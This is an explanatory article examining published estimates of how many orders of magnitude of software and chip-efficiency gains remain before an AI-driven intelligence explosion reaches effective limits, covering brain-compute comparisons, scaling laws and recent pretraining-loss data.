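# How far effective compute can grow before hardware limits end an intelligence explosion

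## What is being estimated, and the main published figures

An intelligence explosion is a steep acceleration in AI progress driven by AI systems themselves. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as a speed-up that packs years of advances into months or less. Much of the debate is about whether such an explosion will start. A separate question is how much AI software and computer chips could improve before both reach their limits.

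The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion and the word "explosion" for it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected an "explosion" as soon as people could set a machine to designing a better machine. Good (1965) gave the argument its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself, and those could do the same. The argument establishes that a loop exists, but it gives no reason to think that each round brings as large an improvement as the one before, and it doesn't show where the rounds end. Good wrote of the later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?",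 and any estimate of a ceiling on AI software requires some version of that guess.

Growth models borrowed from economics measure the loop using the returns to software research, written r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, better software means more research effort, so each doubling of software comes sooner than the last if r is above 1 and later if r is below 1. In the simplest models, software reaches infinity in a finite time if r stays above 1. That is impossible, so there must be an effective limit, or ceiling, beyond which a source of progress yields no further gain in practice. For example, no software could make a pocket calculator match a top human expert (an illustration adapted from Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, 2025). The distance from a starting level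 up to the ceiling is called the headroom. Forethought, a research organisation, has published the most detailed estimates of these ceilings.

For software, the natural starting level is full automation of AI research, when AI can replace every human researcher at an AI company. Forethought calls a system that can do this ASARA. For its calculations, it assumes that 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each researcher, which gives 900 times the labour. No company has fully automated its AI research. The AI developer Anthropic reports, in figures cited by Chan and colleagues, that its systems completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

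### The three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops through which AI can improve AI. In the software loop, AI improves everything about AI systems except the chips, including training algorithms, data, fine-tuning, the tools around a model and the methods it uses at run time. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of firms such as NVIDIA, which designs AI chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds machines for chip factories. The chips get better while the number of factories stays the same. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chips and do the mining, transport and construction this requires.

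The loops differ in generation time, which is the time from an AI to the successor it helps to produce. In the software loop, most of that time goes on training a new model, which takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing model takes far less. A factory can start printing a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that printing as many new chips as already exist would take about a year, because NVIDIA's AI chip revenue has doubled roughly every 12 months. A new chip factory takes years to build. Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to be automated in the same order, because software research is entirely virtual and AI companies hold the data on their own work, whereas chip research depends more on specialised knowledge passed from master to apprentice.

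These loops allow three kinds of intelligence explosion. A software intelligence explosion needs only the first loop and can run on a fixed stock of chips. An AI-technology intelligence explosion needs both better software and better chips. A full-stack intelligence explosion needs all three loops, including the robots that build more chips. The ceiling on software therefore limits the first kind, and the ceilings on software and chip technology jointly limit the second.

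### Effective compute

To add up gains from software and gains from chips, researchers need a common unit. They start from compute, the amount of computing work, and count it in FLOP; one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers in floating-point form. Effective compute is the amount of computing that would match a system's performance if software had stayed at some reference level. A contributor to the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, writes it as a product:

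effective compute = physical compute × software efficiency

If a developer increases its number of chips tenfold and its software efficiency a hundredfold, its effective compute grows by a factor of 10 × 100 = 1,000. Because the factors multiply, it is convenient to count growth in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, and six OOMs are a factor of a million. The developer in this example gains one OOM from chips and two from software, for a total of three.

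In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown made an early estimate of growth in effective compute. They multiplied a 300,000-fold rise in the compute behind large experiments by a 25-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, which gives 7.5 million, or about 6.9 orders of magnitude. They called the result "somewhat defensible" if the capabilities of interest were defined narrowly, and doubted how well the 25-fold figure represented AI as a whole.

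More recent estimates of the software factor still disagree. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the compute a language model needs for a given performance has halved about every eight months, or a little under half an order of magnitude a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter, one contributor's personal best guess, not the organisation's, is a factor of ten a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. That guess also covers tuning after the main training run. Software progress of 13 orders of magnitude would take about 29 years at the slower rate and 13 years at the faster one. An intelligence explosion would shorten these times without raising the ceiling.

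Many models hold the chip stock fixed, so that any change in effective compute must come from software. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, fixes both the chips and the number of human researchers, arguing that compute is unlikely to join the feedback loop over the short periods in question. Forethought fixes the chips too, and calls this conservative because a real company would keep adding them. But a fixed stock also limits software research, because researchers need chips for experiments that test new algorithms.

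Authors also use these words for different quantities, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Tadepalli measures effective compute in researcher-equivalents, the research labour that AI systems can supply when they run on the fixed chips. The speed simulation in Forethought's paper uses a similar unit, in which software has doubled when an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies of the AI. The ceilings are measured in training efficiency, which doubles when a training run needs half as much compute to reach a given capability. Forethought assumes that training efficiency has doubled every six months and software, counted in copies, every three. On that assumption, one OOM of training efficiency corresponds to two OOMs of copies. All software headroom figures below are in training efficiency.

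### Two readings of a software gain

A software gain of one OOM can mean that a developer reaches the same capability as before with a tenth of the compute, or that it uses the same compute to reach a capability that would have taken ten times as much with the old software. Epoch AI's newsletter describes each software improvement as a shift in the curve that relates compute to capability. If the new curve is parallel to the old one, the gain is the same factor at every point on the curve, and the two meanings agree.

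The curves may well not be parallel, in which case the gain from better algorithms depends on the scale of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the LSTM, an older design of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and also counts later refinements. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small training run, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.3 OOMs. When the same results are extended to 10²³ FLOP, as in Epoch AI's newsletter, the estimated gain is more than 20,000-fold, or 4.3 OOMs, though this extrapolates about five OOMs beyond the experiments.

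*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, describes effective compute as a relative measure because it depends on which performance test is used to match old and new software. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model, warns that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for things AI can already do faster than they extend what AI can do. Effective compute merges these two kinds of progress into one number, which *GATE* accepts as a useful simplification.

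Forethought intends its ceilings in the upward sense, as limits on how much more capability the same training compute could yield. The top of the range in its August 2025 paper is 16 OOMs, counted from a training run assumed to take 10²⁸ FLOP. Read upwards, this means that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would one day perform as well as a run of 10⁴⁴ FLOP would with the original software. Read downwards, it would implausibly mean producing a fully automated AI researcher with 10¹² FLOP, which a present-day chip can perform on about a tenth of a joule. Forethought accepts that the downward limits could be much smaller, because training such a system requires some minimum of computation.

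This makes the estimate less absurd but harder to support with evidence. Nobody can carry out a run of 10⁴⁴ FLOP, or compare anything with the system it would produce, which is the top of the range. Much of the historical record also consists of downward measurements. According to the post in Epoch AI's newsletter, a common method is to fix a level of capability and track the fall in the compute needed to reach it. For image recognition, Forethought cites one such estimate in which efficiency doubles every 16 months, while Epoch's analysis has it doubling every nine. The measured rate of past software progress therefore depends on the method, and it is only indirect evidence about an upward ceiling.

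### The published figures

Three Forethought publications from 2025 contain the main estimates. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a short research note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, came out in February. The same three authors used its results in their March paper on the types of intelligence explosion. An August paper modelled a software explosion in more detail and revised the software figure.

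| Publication | Software headroom | Chip-technology headroom | Form of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues, February 2025 | about 13 OOMs | about 6 OOMs, of which about 2 within present chip technology | software figure is the midpoint of a range from 9 to 17 |
| Davidson and colleagues, March 2025 | about 13 OOMs in the summary, 12 in the body | about 6 OOMs | single figures, marked "very rough" |
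| Forethought, August 2025 | 6 to 16 OOMs | none, since chips are fixed | range with a midpoint of 11, counted from full automation |

Both software estimates add two parts: the gap between AI training and human learning, and the room for learning to improve beyond the human brain. The February estimate starts from a projected GPT-6 trained with 10²⁹ FLOP, and puts the first part at 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) and the second at 4 to 12. The August estimate starts from a fully automated AI researcher trained with 10²⁸ FLOP. It puts the first part at 2 to 6 OOMs, centred on 4, and the second at 4 to 10, with the top of the range lowered because some gains might have been counted twice. The midpoint of the total therefore fell from 5 + 8 = 13 OOMs to 4 + 7 = 11. One OOM of that drop comes from the new starting point and the other from lowering the top of the range, and neither reflects a new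 measurement.

The bottom of the range fell further, from 9 to 6, because the February note gave no uncertainty for the first part. The 12 in the March paper matches its authors' conversion of software headroom into about four "GPT-sized" jumps, each worth three OOMs, the size of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A difference of one OOM means little in estimates this coarse.

Davidson and colleagues measure chip technology in FLOP per joule, the amount of computing a chip does per unit of energy. Their figures therefore measure how much more computing a fixed supply of energy could support. They estimate that 2 OOMs of improvement remain within CMOS, the transistor technology of today's chips, and 6 OOMs remain before chips reach the Landauer limit. This limit is the minimum energy that a computer must release as heat to erase one bit at a given temperature. Reversible computing, which avoids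 erasing bits, could in principle go beyond it. More chips drawing more energy would be a gain in chip production, which Davidson and colleagues count separately.

Adding the February figures gives 13 + 6 = 19 OOMs for software and chip technology together. However, the software headroom starts from a future AI system and the chip headroom from the chips of early 2025. Any chip progress made before AI research is fully automated uses up part of the 6 OOMs, so an explosion that begins later has less chip headroom left.

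These are rough estimates by a small group of authors. Tom Davidson did the original thinking for the February note and the March paper, and wrote the August paper with Thomas Houlden, so the broad agreement among the three is not independent confirmation. The February note is labelled a "rough research note". In the August paper, Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say that the distance to the software ceiling involves a fair amount of guesswork. They consider all the model's inputs uncertain, and this one especially so. Not all researchers expect progress to get near this ceiling. Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software explosion would last for more than one OOM of algorithmic progress.

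## The gap between AI training and human learning

The first part of the software estimate compares the computation a human brain performs while learning a profession with the computation a developer uses to train an AI to do the same work. If training the AI takes more, the brain already learns more efficiently, and software has room to improve by at least the size of that gap.

### A human lifetime in FLOP

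Forethought and Davidson and colleagues both put human lifetime learning at 10²⁴ FLOP. This is the brain's rate of computing multiplied by the time a person takes to grow up and train:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

A billion seconds is about 32 years. Leaving out sleep would cut the total by about a third, which hardly matters on this scale. The estimate of the brain's computation per second is far less certain. It comes from Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Nobody can measure a brain's FLOP count directly, so Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. One method counts the signals between neurons. Between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ cross the brain's synapses each second, and allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each gives a range from 10¹³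 to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed.

The gap in OOMs is then the difference between the exponents. It is 28 − 24 = 4 OOMs for the August paper's assumed training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, and 5 for the February note's 10²⁹. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also gives a 100,000-fold gap, or 5 OOMs, but it adds little independent support because MacAskill also co-wrote the February note.

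Forethought estimates the gap at 4 OOMs, with a range of 2 to 6 because both the training run and the brain's computing are uncertain. Carlsmith's range for the brain is enough to produce that spread on its own. If the brain performs 10¹³ FLOP per second, a lifetime of learning takes 10²² FLOP, 6 OOMs less than the assumed training run of 10²⁸ FLOP. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a lifetime takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the gap is 2 OOMs. If the assumed training run may also be wrong by one OOM in either direction, the range becomes 1 to 7. In the unlikely case that matching the brain takes 10²¹ FLOP per second, a lifetime takes 10³⁰ FLOP, a hundred times the assumed training run. AI training would then already be more efficient than human learning, and this part of the headroom would not exist.

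The 10²⁴ FLOP estimate for human learning leaves out evolution, which spent hundreds of millions of years shaping the brain a baby starts with, whereas a model starts from random numbers. This omission matters less than it might seem. Forethought points out that the genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, while the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, so a person can inherit a good way of learning but not much detailed knowledge. The 10²⁸ FLOP figure for AI training also leaves out the experiments developers use to find learning methods before the final training run.

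The other objection is that one training run produces a system that knows something of nearly every field, while a human lifetime produces one specialist. Ten thousand human specialists, at 10²⁴ FLOP each, would need 10²⁸ FLOP in total, as much as the assumed training run. This comparison overstates the effect of breadth, because the specialists would all spend years learning the same basics, but some of the 4 OOMs probably comes from breadth that a single human learner lacks. Better software could recover that part only by training a narrower system.

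### The assumption about running the AI

Comparing the compute that an AI and a human use in training is fair only if both do equally good work per unit of compute once trained. Forethought therefore assumes that its automated researcher matches a human expert on this measure. If the brain runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so does an AI doing the expert's job at human speed. Davidson and colleagues make the same assumption for GPT-6 but acknowledge that one of its computations might be worth more or less than one of the brain's.

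Suppose instead that the AI needs ten times as much compute as the brain for the same hour of work. Its software is then 4 OOMs behind the brain in training and 1 OOM behind in running. Developers can trade training compute against running compute, because a smaller model trained on more data can match a larger one and takes less compute to run. If, as a simplification, a tenfold cut in one requires a tenfold increase in the other, bringing running compute down to the brain's level would raise the training run to 10²⁹ FLOP and the training gap to 5 OOMs. If the AI needed only a tenth of the brain's compute to run, the same trade in reverse would shrink the training gap to 3 OOMs.

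According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), developers train leading models on up to 100 times as much data as would be best for training compute alone, so that the models are cheap to run. Part of any gap between such a model and a human learner therefore comes from the developer's choice to reduce running costs.

The assumption at least fits Forethought's definition of full automation, in which 30 AI systems running at 30 times human speed replace each researcher. A three-month training run of 10²⁸ FLOP needs chips that deliver about 1.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. If each human-speed expert needs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same chips could run about 1.3 million of them, or 43,000 at 30 times human speed. Forethought's illustration has 30,000 such systems.

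However, this agreement depends on the middle estimate for the brain. If the brain runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and the AI only matches its efficiency, the same chips can run only about 430 experts at 30 times human speed. A company with those chips could reach full automation, as Forethought defines it, only if its AI were far more efficient than the brain at run time. So the bottom of the 2-to-6 range, where human learning takes a lot of compute, is hard to reconcile with run-time parity. Forethought varies the value within that range without adjusting its run-time assumption.

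### The sum with known training runs

No one has reported a training run of 10²⁸ or 10²⁹ FLOP. Davidson and colleagues reached 10²⁹ by assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by the same factor as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. OpenAI has since built GPT-6.2, but the chart of its models released in November 2026 does not give their training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 model whose training run is among the largest with a public outside estimate. It estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, a 2023 model. The table repeats the subtraction for these two runs and the two assumed ones, using three values for the brain.

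| Training run | FLOP | Gap if the brain runs at 10¹³ FLOP per second | Gap at 10¹⁵ | Gap at 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 OOMs | 1.3 OOMs | −0.7 OOMs |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4.7 OOMs | 2.7 OOMs | 0.7 OOMs |
| First automated AI researcher (August paper) | 10²⁸ | 6 OOMs | 4 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| GPT-6, as projected in February 2025 | 10²⁹ | 7 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 3 OOMs |

The first two rows understate the gap, because neither model could do a human researcher's whole job, and matching one with the software of the time would have taken a larger run. They still show how heavily the estimate depends on the size of the run that first automates AI research. If a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, were enough, the central estimate of the gap would be 3 OOMs, and Forethought's midpoint for the whole software headroom would drop from 11 to 10 OOMs.

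### Measured software progress

Forethought cites a finding by Epoch AI that software advances raised the efficiency of training a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by 2 OOMs in three years. It adds that Epoch has no examples of much bigger gains over any period. A gain of 2 OOMs is half of the central 4-OOM gap to human learning, and less than a fifth of the 11 OOMs in the full estimate. Forethought gives this as a reason for scepticism about its own figure.

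Patel and Han took a newer measurement by training many small models themselves. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public training text dataset, then trained combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At the largest size, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models had made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of roughly 44-fold, or 1.6 OOMs, in six years.

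| Measurement or estimate | OOMs per year | Years to close a 4-OOM gap |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 0.27 | 15 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compute halving every eight months | 0.45 | 9 |
| Epoch AI on GPT-2, over three years | 0.67 | 6 |
| Best guess of a contributor to Epoch AI's newsletter | 1 | 4 |

Patel and Han's rate is the lowest, and there are good reasons to think it understates progress at the leading companies. Their runs are nine OOMs smaller than the one Forethought assumes, they used only public methods, and they left out everything developers do to a model after its first stage of training. They also argue that better model designs mattered mainly because they made very large runs possible, by stopping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measuring efficiency at small scale misses this benefit. However,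 their estimate of the gains from better data could be too high for large models. Careful selection of training text helps small models a great deal because they have little capacity, but it may matter less for large models, which can absorb nearly everything.

Companies have better figures on their own progress but publish few of them. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented numbers to show how they probably calculate these figures. In his example, a company trains a model on 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one on 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It uses the 2025 scaling curve, which relates compute to performance, to estimate that the old software would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. Software efficiency has therefore risen by a factor of 10²⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold gains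 a year come from calculations like this. Such figures measure progress at the scale that matters here, though growth in compute between the two runs inflates them somewhat.

### The 2026 data on pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI released an unusual amount of evidence about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict a sample of OpenAI's own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards progress at this kind of prediction as the key to understanding progress in AI generally. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score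 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

The evaluation organisation METR analysed the data for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate would lower loss by about 0.12, which is more than four years at the old rate would lower it.

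The break alone doesn't show that software improved seven times as fast, because loss depends on effective compute, which grows with both physical compute and better software. Suppose the old software would have needed a run 1,000 times larger to reach a new model's loss. If the developer used 100 times as much physical compute, better software supplied the remaining factor of 10, or one OOM. If it used 10 times as much, software supplied a factor of 100, or two OOMs. The loss chart would look the same in both cases, so researchers also need to know the training compute behind each point. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) asked for the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

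*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation in which both factors jumped together. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once in a model from around March 2026, and then used the spare compute that had built up. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described that model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, only that any alternative has to be better than it.

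If this is right, the flat years and the steep months should be averaged together. Loss has fallen by an average of between 0.04 and 0.05 a year since 2022, about twice the old rate. The software component would be partly a backlog of ordinary human research, which a company can release only once.

The way OpenAI measured the curve may also have affected its shape. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change in tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer fits more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and progress in the flat years would look smaller than it was. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of held-out text is small. The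 sample is also all code, so a company that put more code into its training data would probably lower the loss without learning to train more efficiently in general.

Loss also does not measure a large part of software progress. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning models. Kaplan published a falling loss curve for Anthropic's models in reply to OpenAI, and stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, a model learns to solve science problems and write code, among other things.

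*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) estimates how much open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, improve in ways that loss does not measure. It compares reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their scores on an index that combines many capability tests rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models (95% interval 35% to 75%). So about half of the improvement in the best open-weight models would have happened without any progress in loss. Some of this half comes from spending more compute on later training, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the closed models of the leading companies.

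The loss data are good evidence that the effective compute behind OpenAI's pretraining jumped in 2026, but weak evidence about how fast software is progressing. They give no reason to multiply the yearly rates in the table above by seven.

### Headroom spent before full automation

An explosion can use only the software gains that remain when it starts. Forethought accounts for this in a variant of its model that begins five years before full automation, when the software ceiling is 9 to 19 OOMs away. By full automation, the ceiling is 6 to 16 OOMs away, because researchers will have already made 3 OOMs of gains. They make about 0.5 OOMs a year for five years, plus a little more with help from AI.

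That help could be much larger. Forethought warns that if full automation made software progress 30 times as fast, weaker systems might already have made it 10 times as fast. At ten times the normal rate, software would gain 5 OOMs in a year, nearly half of the central estimate of 11. The explosion would then start closer to its ceiling, with the easiest improvements already made. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) judges that the labour of AI systems has already made progress about twice as fast. If the doubling applies to training efficiency, software gains about one OOM a year and will use up the 3 OOMs that Forethought set aside in three years instead of five.

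The same post argues that AI is much better at AI research than Davidson had realised, so full automation should come sooner. For any given ceiling, an earlier start gives researchers less time to use up gains beforehand, so more gains remain for the explosion. But an earlier start probably also means a smaller training run. If 10²⁷ FLOP turns out to be enough for full automation, software was already closer to human learning than Forethought assumed, and the first part of its estimate falls by one OOM.

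## How far learning could improve beyond the human brain

Software that learned as efficiently as a person would still have room to improve, because people learn from limited, haphazard data with a brain that evolution shaped under biological constraints. Forethought estimates that AI training could become 4 to 10 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficient than human learning. Matching human learning takes 2 to 6 OOMs, so the full range is 6 to 16 OOMs.

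This part of the estimate is larger but less well supported. The gap to human learning can be estimated by comparing a training run with a brain, but nobody has an example of a general learner that gets more out of each FLOP than a brain does. Davidson therefore asked various people how software might improve on the brain and how big they guessed each gain would be, then had others review the answers, which produced a list of seven gains.

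| Source of gain | Multiplier | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Extending the differences between people | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 |

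### Better data

The range for more data is by far the widest. It comes from a scaling law for language models, and whether that law applies to brains is discussed at length below. The other two data gains are simpler to explain.

Averaged over a lifetime, a machine-learning expert spends at most eight hours a day learning things that matter for AI research, and probably much less, because some of that time goes to subjects like poetry and history. An AI can study for 24 hours a day, which gives it three times as much learning time. Skipping the irrelevant subjects could raise that factor to 10.

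The learning material could also be better. People learn much faster when an outstanding teacher has carefully organised a subject, but hardly anyone has such a teacher for every subject. Forethought expects AI to produce even better courses, including demonstrations of work beyond any human's ability, and guesses a gain of at least 3-fold and plausibly 300-fold. Patel and Han found that six years of improvements in public training text made small models 12 times as efficient to train. Their result falls within Forethought's range, but it measures improvement over earlier web text rather than over a human education.

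One objection is that much of human learning happens before school, as infants build a basic model of the world. Evolution has had a very long time to make this early learning efficient. If nothing can shorten those first 2 years out of 30, better teaching in the other 28 can cut the total by at most a factor of 15, whereas Forethought's upper figures for relevance and quality multiply to 3,000. However, the limit of 15 applies to reaching the same ability with less computation. Forethought means gains in ability, and a learner could become more capable by spending the other 28 years on far better material.

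### Better learners

The next gain comes from escaping the brain's physical constraints. Signals travel slowly across the brain's three-dimensional structure, which rules out some ways of organising a computation. The brain also can't share weights, or use one set of connection strengths in several places at once, as the Transformer does. And each synapse changes only in response to what happens near it, whereas an AI's training method can adjust every part of a network based on its final error. Forethought guesses that escaping these constraints would bring a gain of a factor of 3 to 100. But it notes that AI chips have constraints of their own, such as the time it takes to fetch data from memory, and that the brain's hardware and software evolved together, whereas nobody can redesign a fixed stock of chips to suit new software.

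Today's AI already has weight sharing and non-local learning, yet Forethought expects the first automated researcher to learn about 10,000 times less efficiently than a person, so these features are not enough by themselves. To learn more efficiently than the brain, software would have to combine them with whatever makes the brain so efficient, and the two may not work well together.

Some people are much more able than others with brains of about the same size. Combining all the best mutations, and making more changes of the same kind, might raise human intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Forethought roughly estimates that doubling the computation in a lifetime of learning is worth about 30 IQ points, so 100 points is equivalent to about 3.3 doublings, or a factor of 10. A gain of 100 points is far outside the range where anyone could check this conversion, because on the usual IQ scale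 fewer than one person in ten billion would score that far above the average.

Better learning algorithms are possible because evolution searches blindly and often gets stuck on poor solutions. Forethought's example is a giraffe nerve that runs down the neck and back up, ending close to where it began. The genome's small size also limits how complex the brain's learning algorithm can be, whereas AI could write much longer programs or hand-code knowledge. The range of 3 to 30 is the least well supported of the seven. Davidson added this item after a reviewer pointed out that there could be other improvements, and has described it as essentially standing for all of them.

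Better coordination would improve how trained systems work together, whereas the other six gains on the list increase what a single learner gets from its training. People coordinate through language, which is slow and loses information, but copies of an AI could pass their internal states directly to one another. That could well make a large team 3 to 10 times as effective.

### Multiplying the factors

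The low ends of the seven ranges multiply to 10 × 3⁶ = 7,290, or 3.9 OOMs. The high ends multiply to

10⁵ × 10 × 300 × 100 × 10 × 30 × 10 = 9 × 10¹³

which is 14 OOMs. Forethought considers the high end extreme and suspects that it counted some gains twice, so it lowers the top to 10 and leaves the bottom at 4.

The size of this cut is partly an accident. Forethought originally added up the high ends to 12 OOMs, which was also the top of the range in the February note. Lukas Finnveden, a commenter on the paper, redid the sum and got 14. Davidson corrected the sum but kept the top of the range at 10, so the cut grew from 2 OOMs to 4 without any new argument.

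Multiplying all the low ends, or all the high ends, also misrepresents the likely range. Suppose that each gain is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, measured in OOMs, and that the gains are independent. The average total is then the sum of the midpoints, 8.9 OOMs. The variance of each gain is the square of the width of its range in OOMs, divided by 12. More data contributes 4² ÷ 12 = 1.33 and the other six gains together contribute 0.68, so the total variance is 2.01 and the standard deviation is 1.4 OOMs.

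On these assumptions, the total has a 90% chance of falling between 6.6 and 11.2 OOMs. Totals near 4 or 14 are almost impossible, because all seven gains would have to be low at once or high at once. There is about a 1% chance that the total is below 6 and about a 25% chance that it is above 10. If every value from 4 to 10 is equally likely instead, the average is 7 and a third of the probability lies below 6. Taken at face value, Forethought's own inputs therefore give a figure about 2 OOMs higher than the one it uses.

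But the gains are probably not independent. If the brain is close to the best learner possible with a given amount of computation, then the gains from physical constraints, individual differences and better algorithms will all be small. The people who made the guesses may also share a bias that makes all seven numbers too high or all too low. If the gains were perfectly correlated, every total from 3.9 to 14 would be equally likely, and the standard deviation would double to 2.9 OOMs. The actual correlation is presumably somewhere between zero and perfect.

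Separately, the gains may overlap, and there is some experimental evidence of this. The improvements tested in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* together gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, whereas multiplying their separate gains predicts 21.7-fold. In OOMs, the actual gain was about a third smaller than predicted. If Forethought's seven gains overlapped to the same degree, the top of the range would fall from 14 OOMs to 9.4, close to where Forethought put it, and the bottom would fall from 3.9 to 2.6. Forethought lowered only the top, but double counting is a reason to lower the bottom as well.

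The comparison is loose because the experiments used small models and the improvements ranged from minor ones, such as a different activation function, to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. It still suggests that 4 OOMs is not a safe minimum. That minimum comes from multiplying a factor of 10 for more data by six factors of 3, on the assumption that none of those six gains fails or duplicates another.

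In a March 2025 version of their research note, Davidson and colleagues use the same range of 4 to 10 OOMs. Adding their 5 OOMs for the gap to human learning gives a total of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. They add that software will probably improve in ways besides training efficiency, which would raise the total somewhat.

### Whether the brain has too little data

More data accounts for 3 of the 8.9 OOMs at the centre of the product and for two-thirds of the variance. The argument for it comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, widely known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. They trained language models of many sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the loss:

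loss = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The 1.69 is the loss that no model can avoid, the middle term is the loss from too small a model, and the last term is the loss from too little data. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. The best balance is around 20 tokens per parameter.

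Forethought applies this to the brain by counting each of its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses as a parameter and each second of life as a data point, which makes about 10⁹ data points in 30 years. The brain then has 100,000 parameters for every data point, when the law recommends 20 data points for every parameter. In the law's terms it is severely undertrained, and a smaller brain with more experience could do just as well on much less computation. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated the saving at 4.5 OOMs. Forethought reports this result without the working, but the published formula reproduces it:

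1. A lifetime of 10²⁴ FLOP with 10¹⁴ parameters allows for 10²⁴ ÷ (6 × 10¹⁴) = 1.7 × 10⁹ data points.
2. The formula then gives the brain a loss of 1.69 + 0.01 + 1.07 = 2.77. Nearly all of the avoidable loss comes from too little data.
3. The cheapest model with the same loss has about 390 million parameters and learns from 14 billion tokens, which takes 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.
4. The saving is 10²⁴ ÷ (3.2 × 10¹⁹), or about 31,000-fold, which is 4.5 OOMs.

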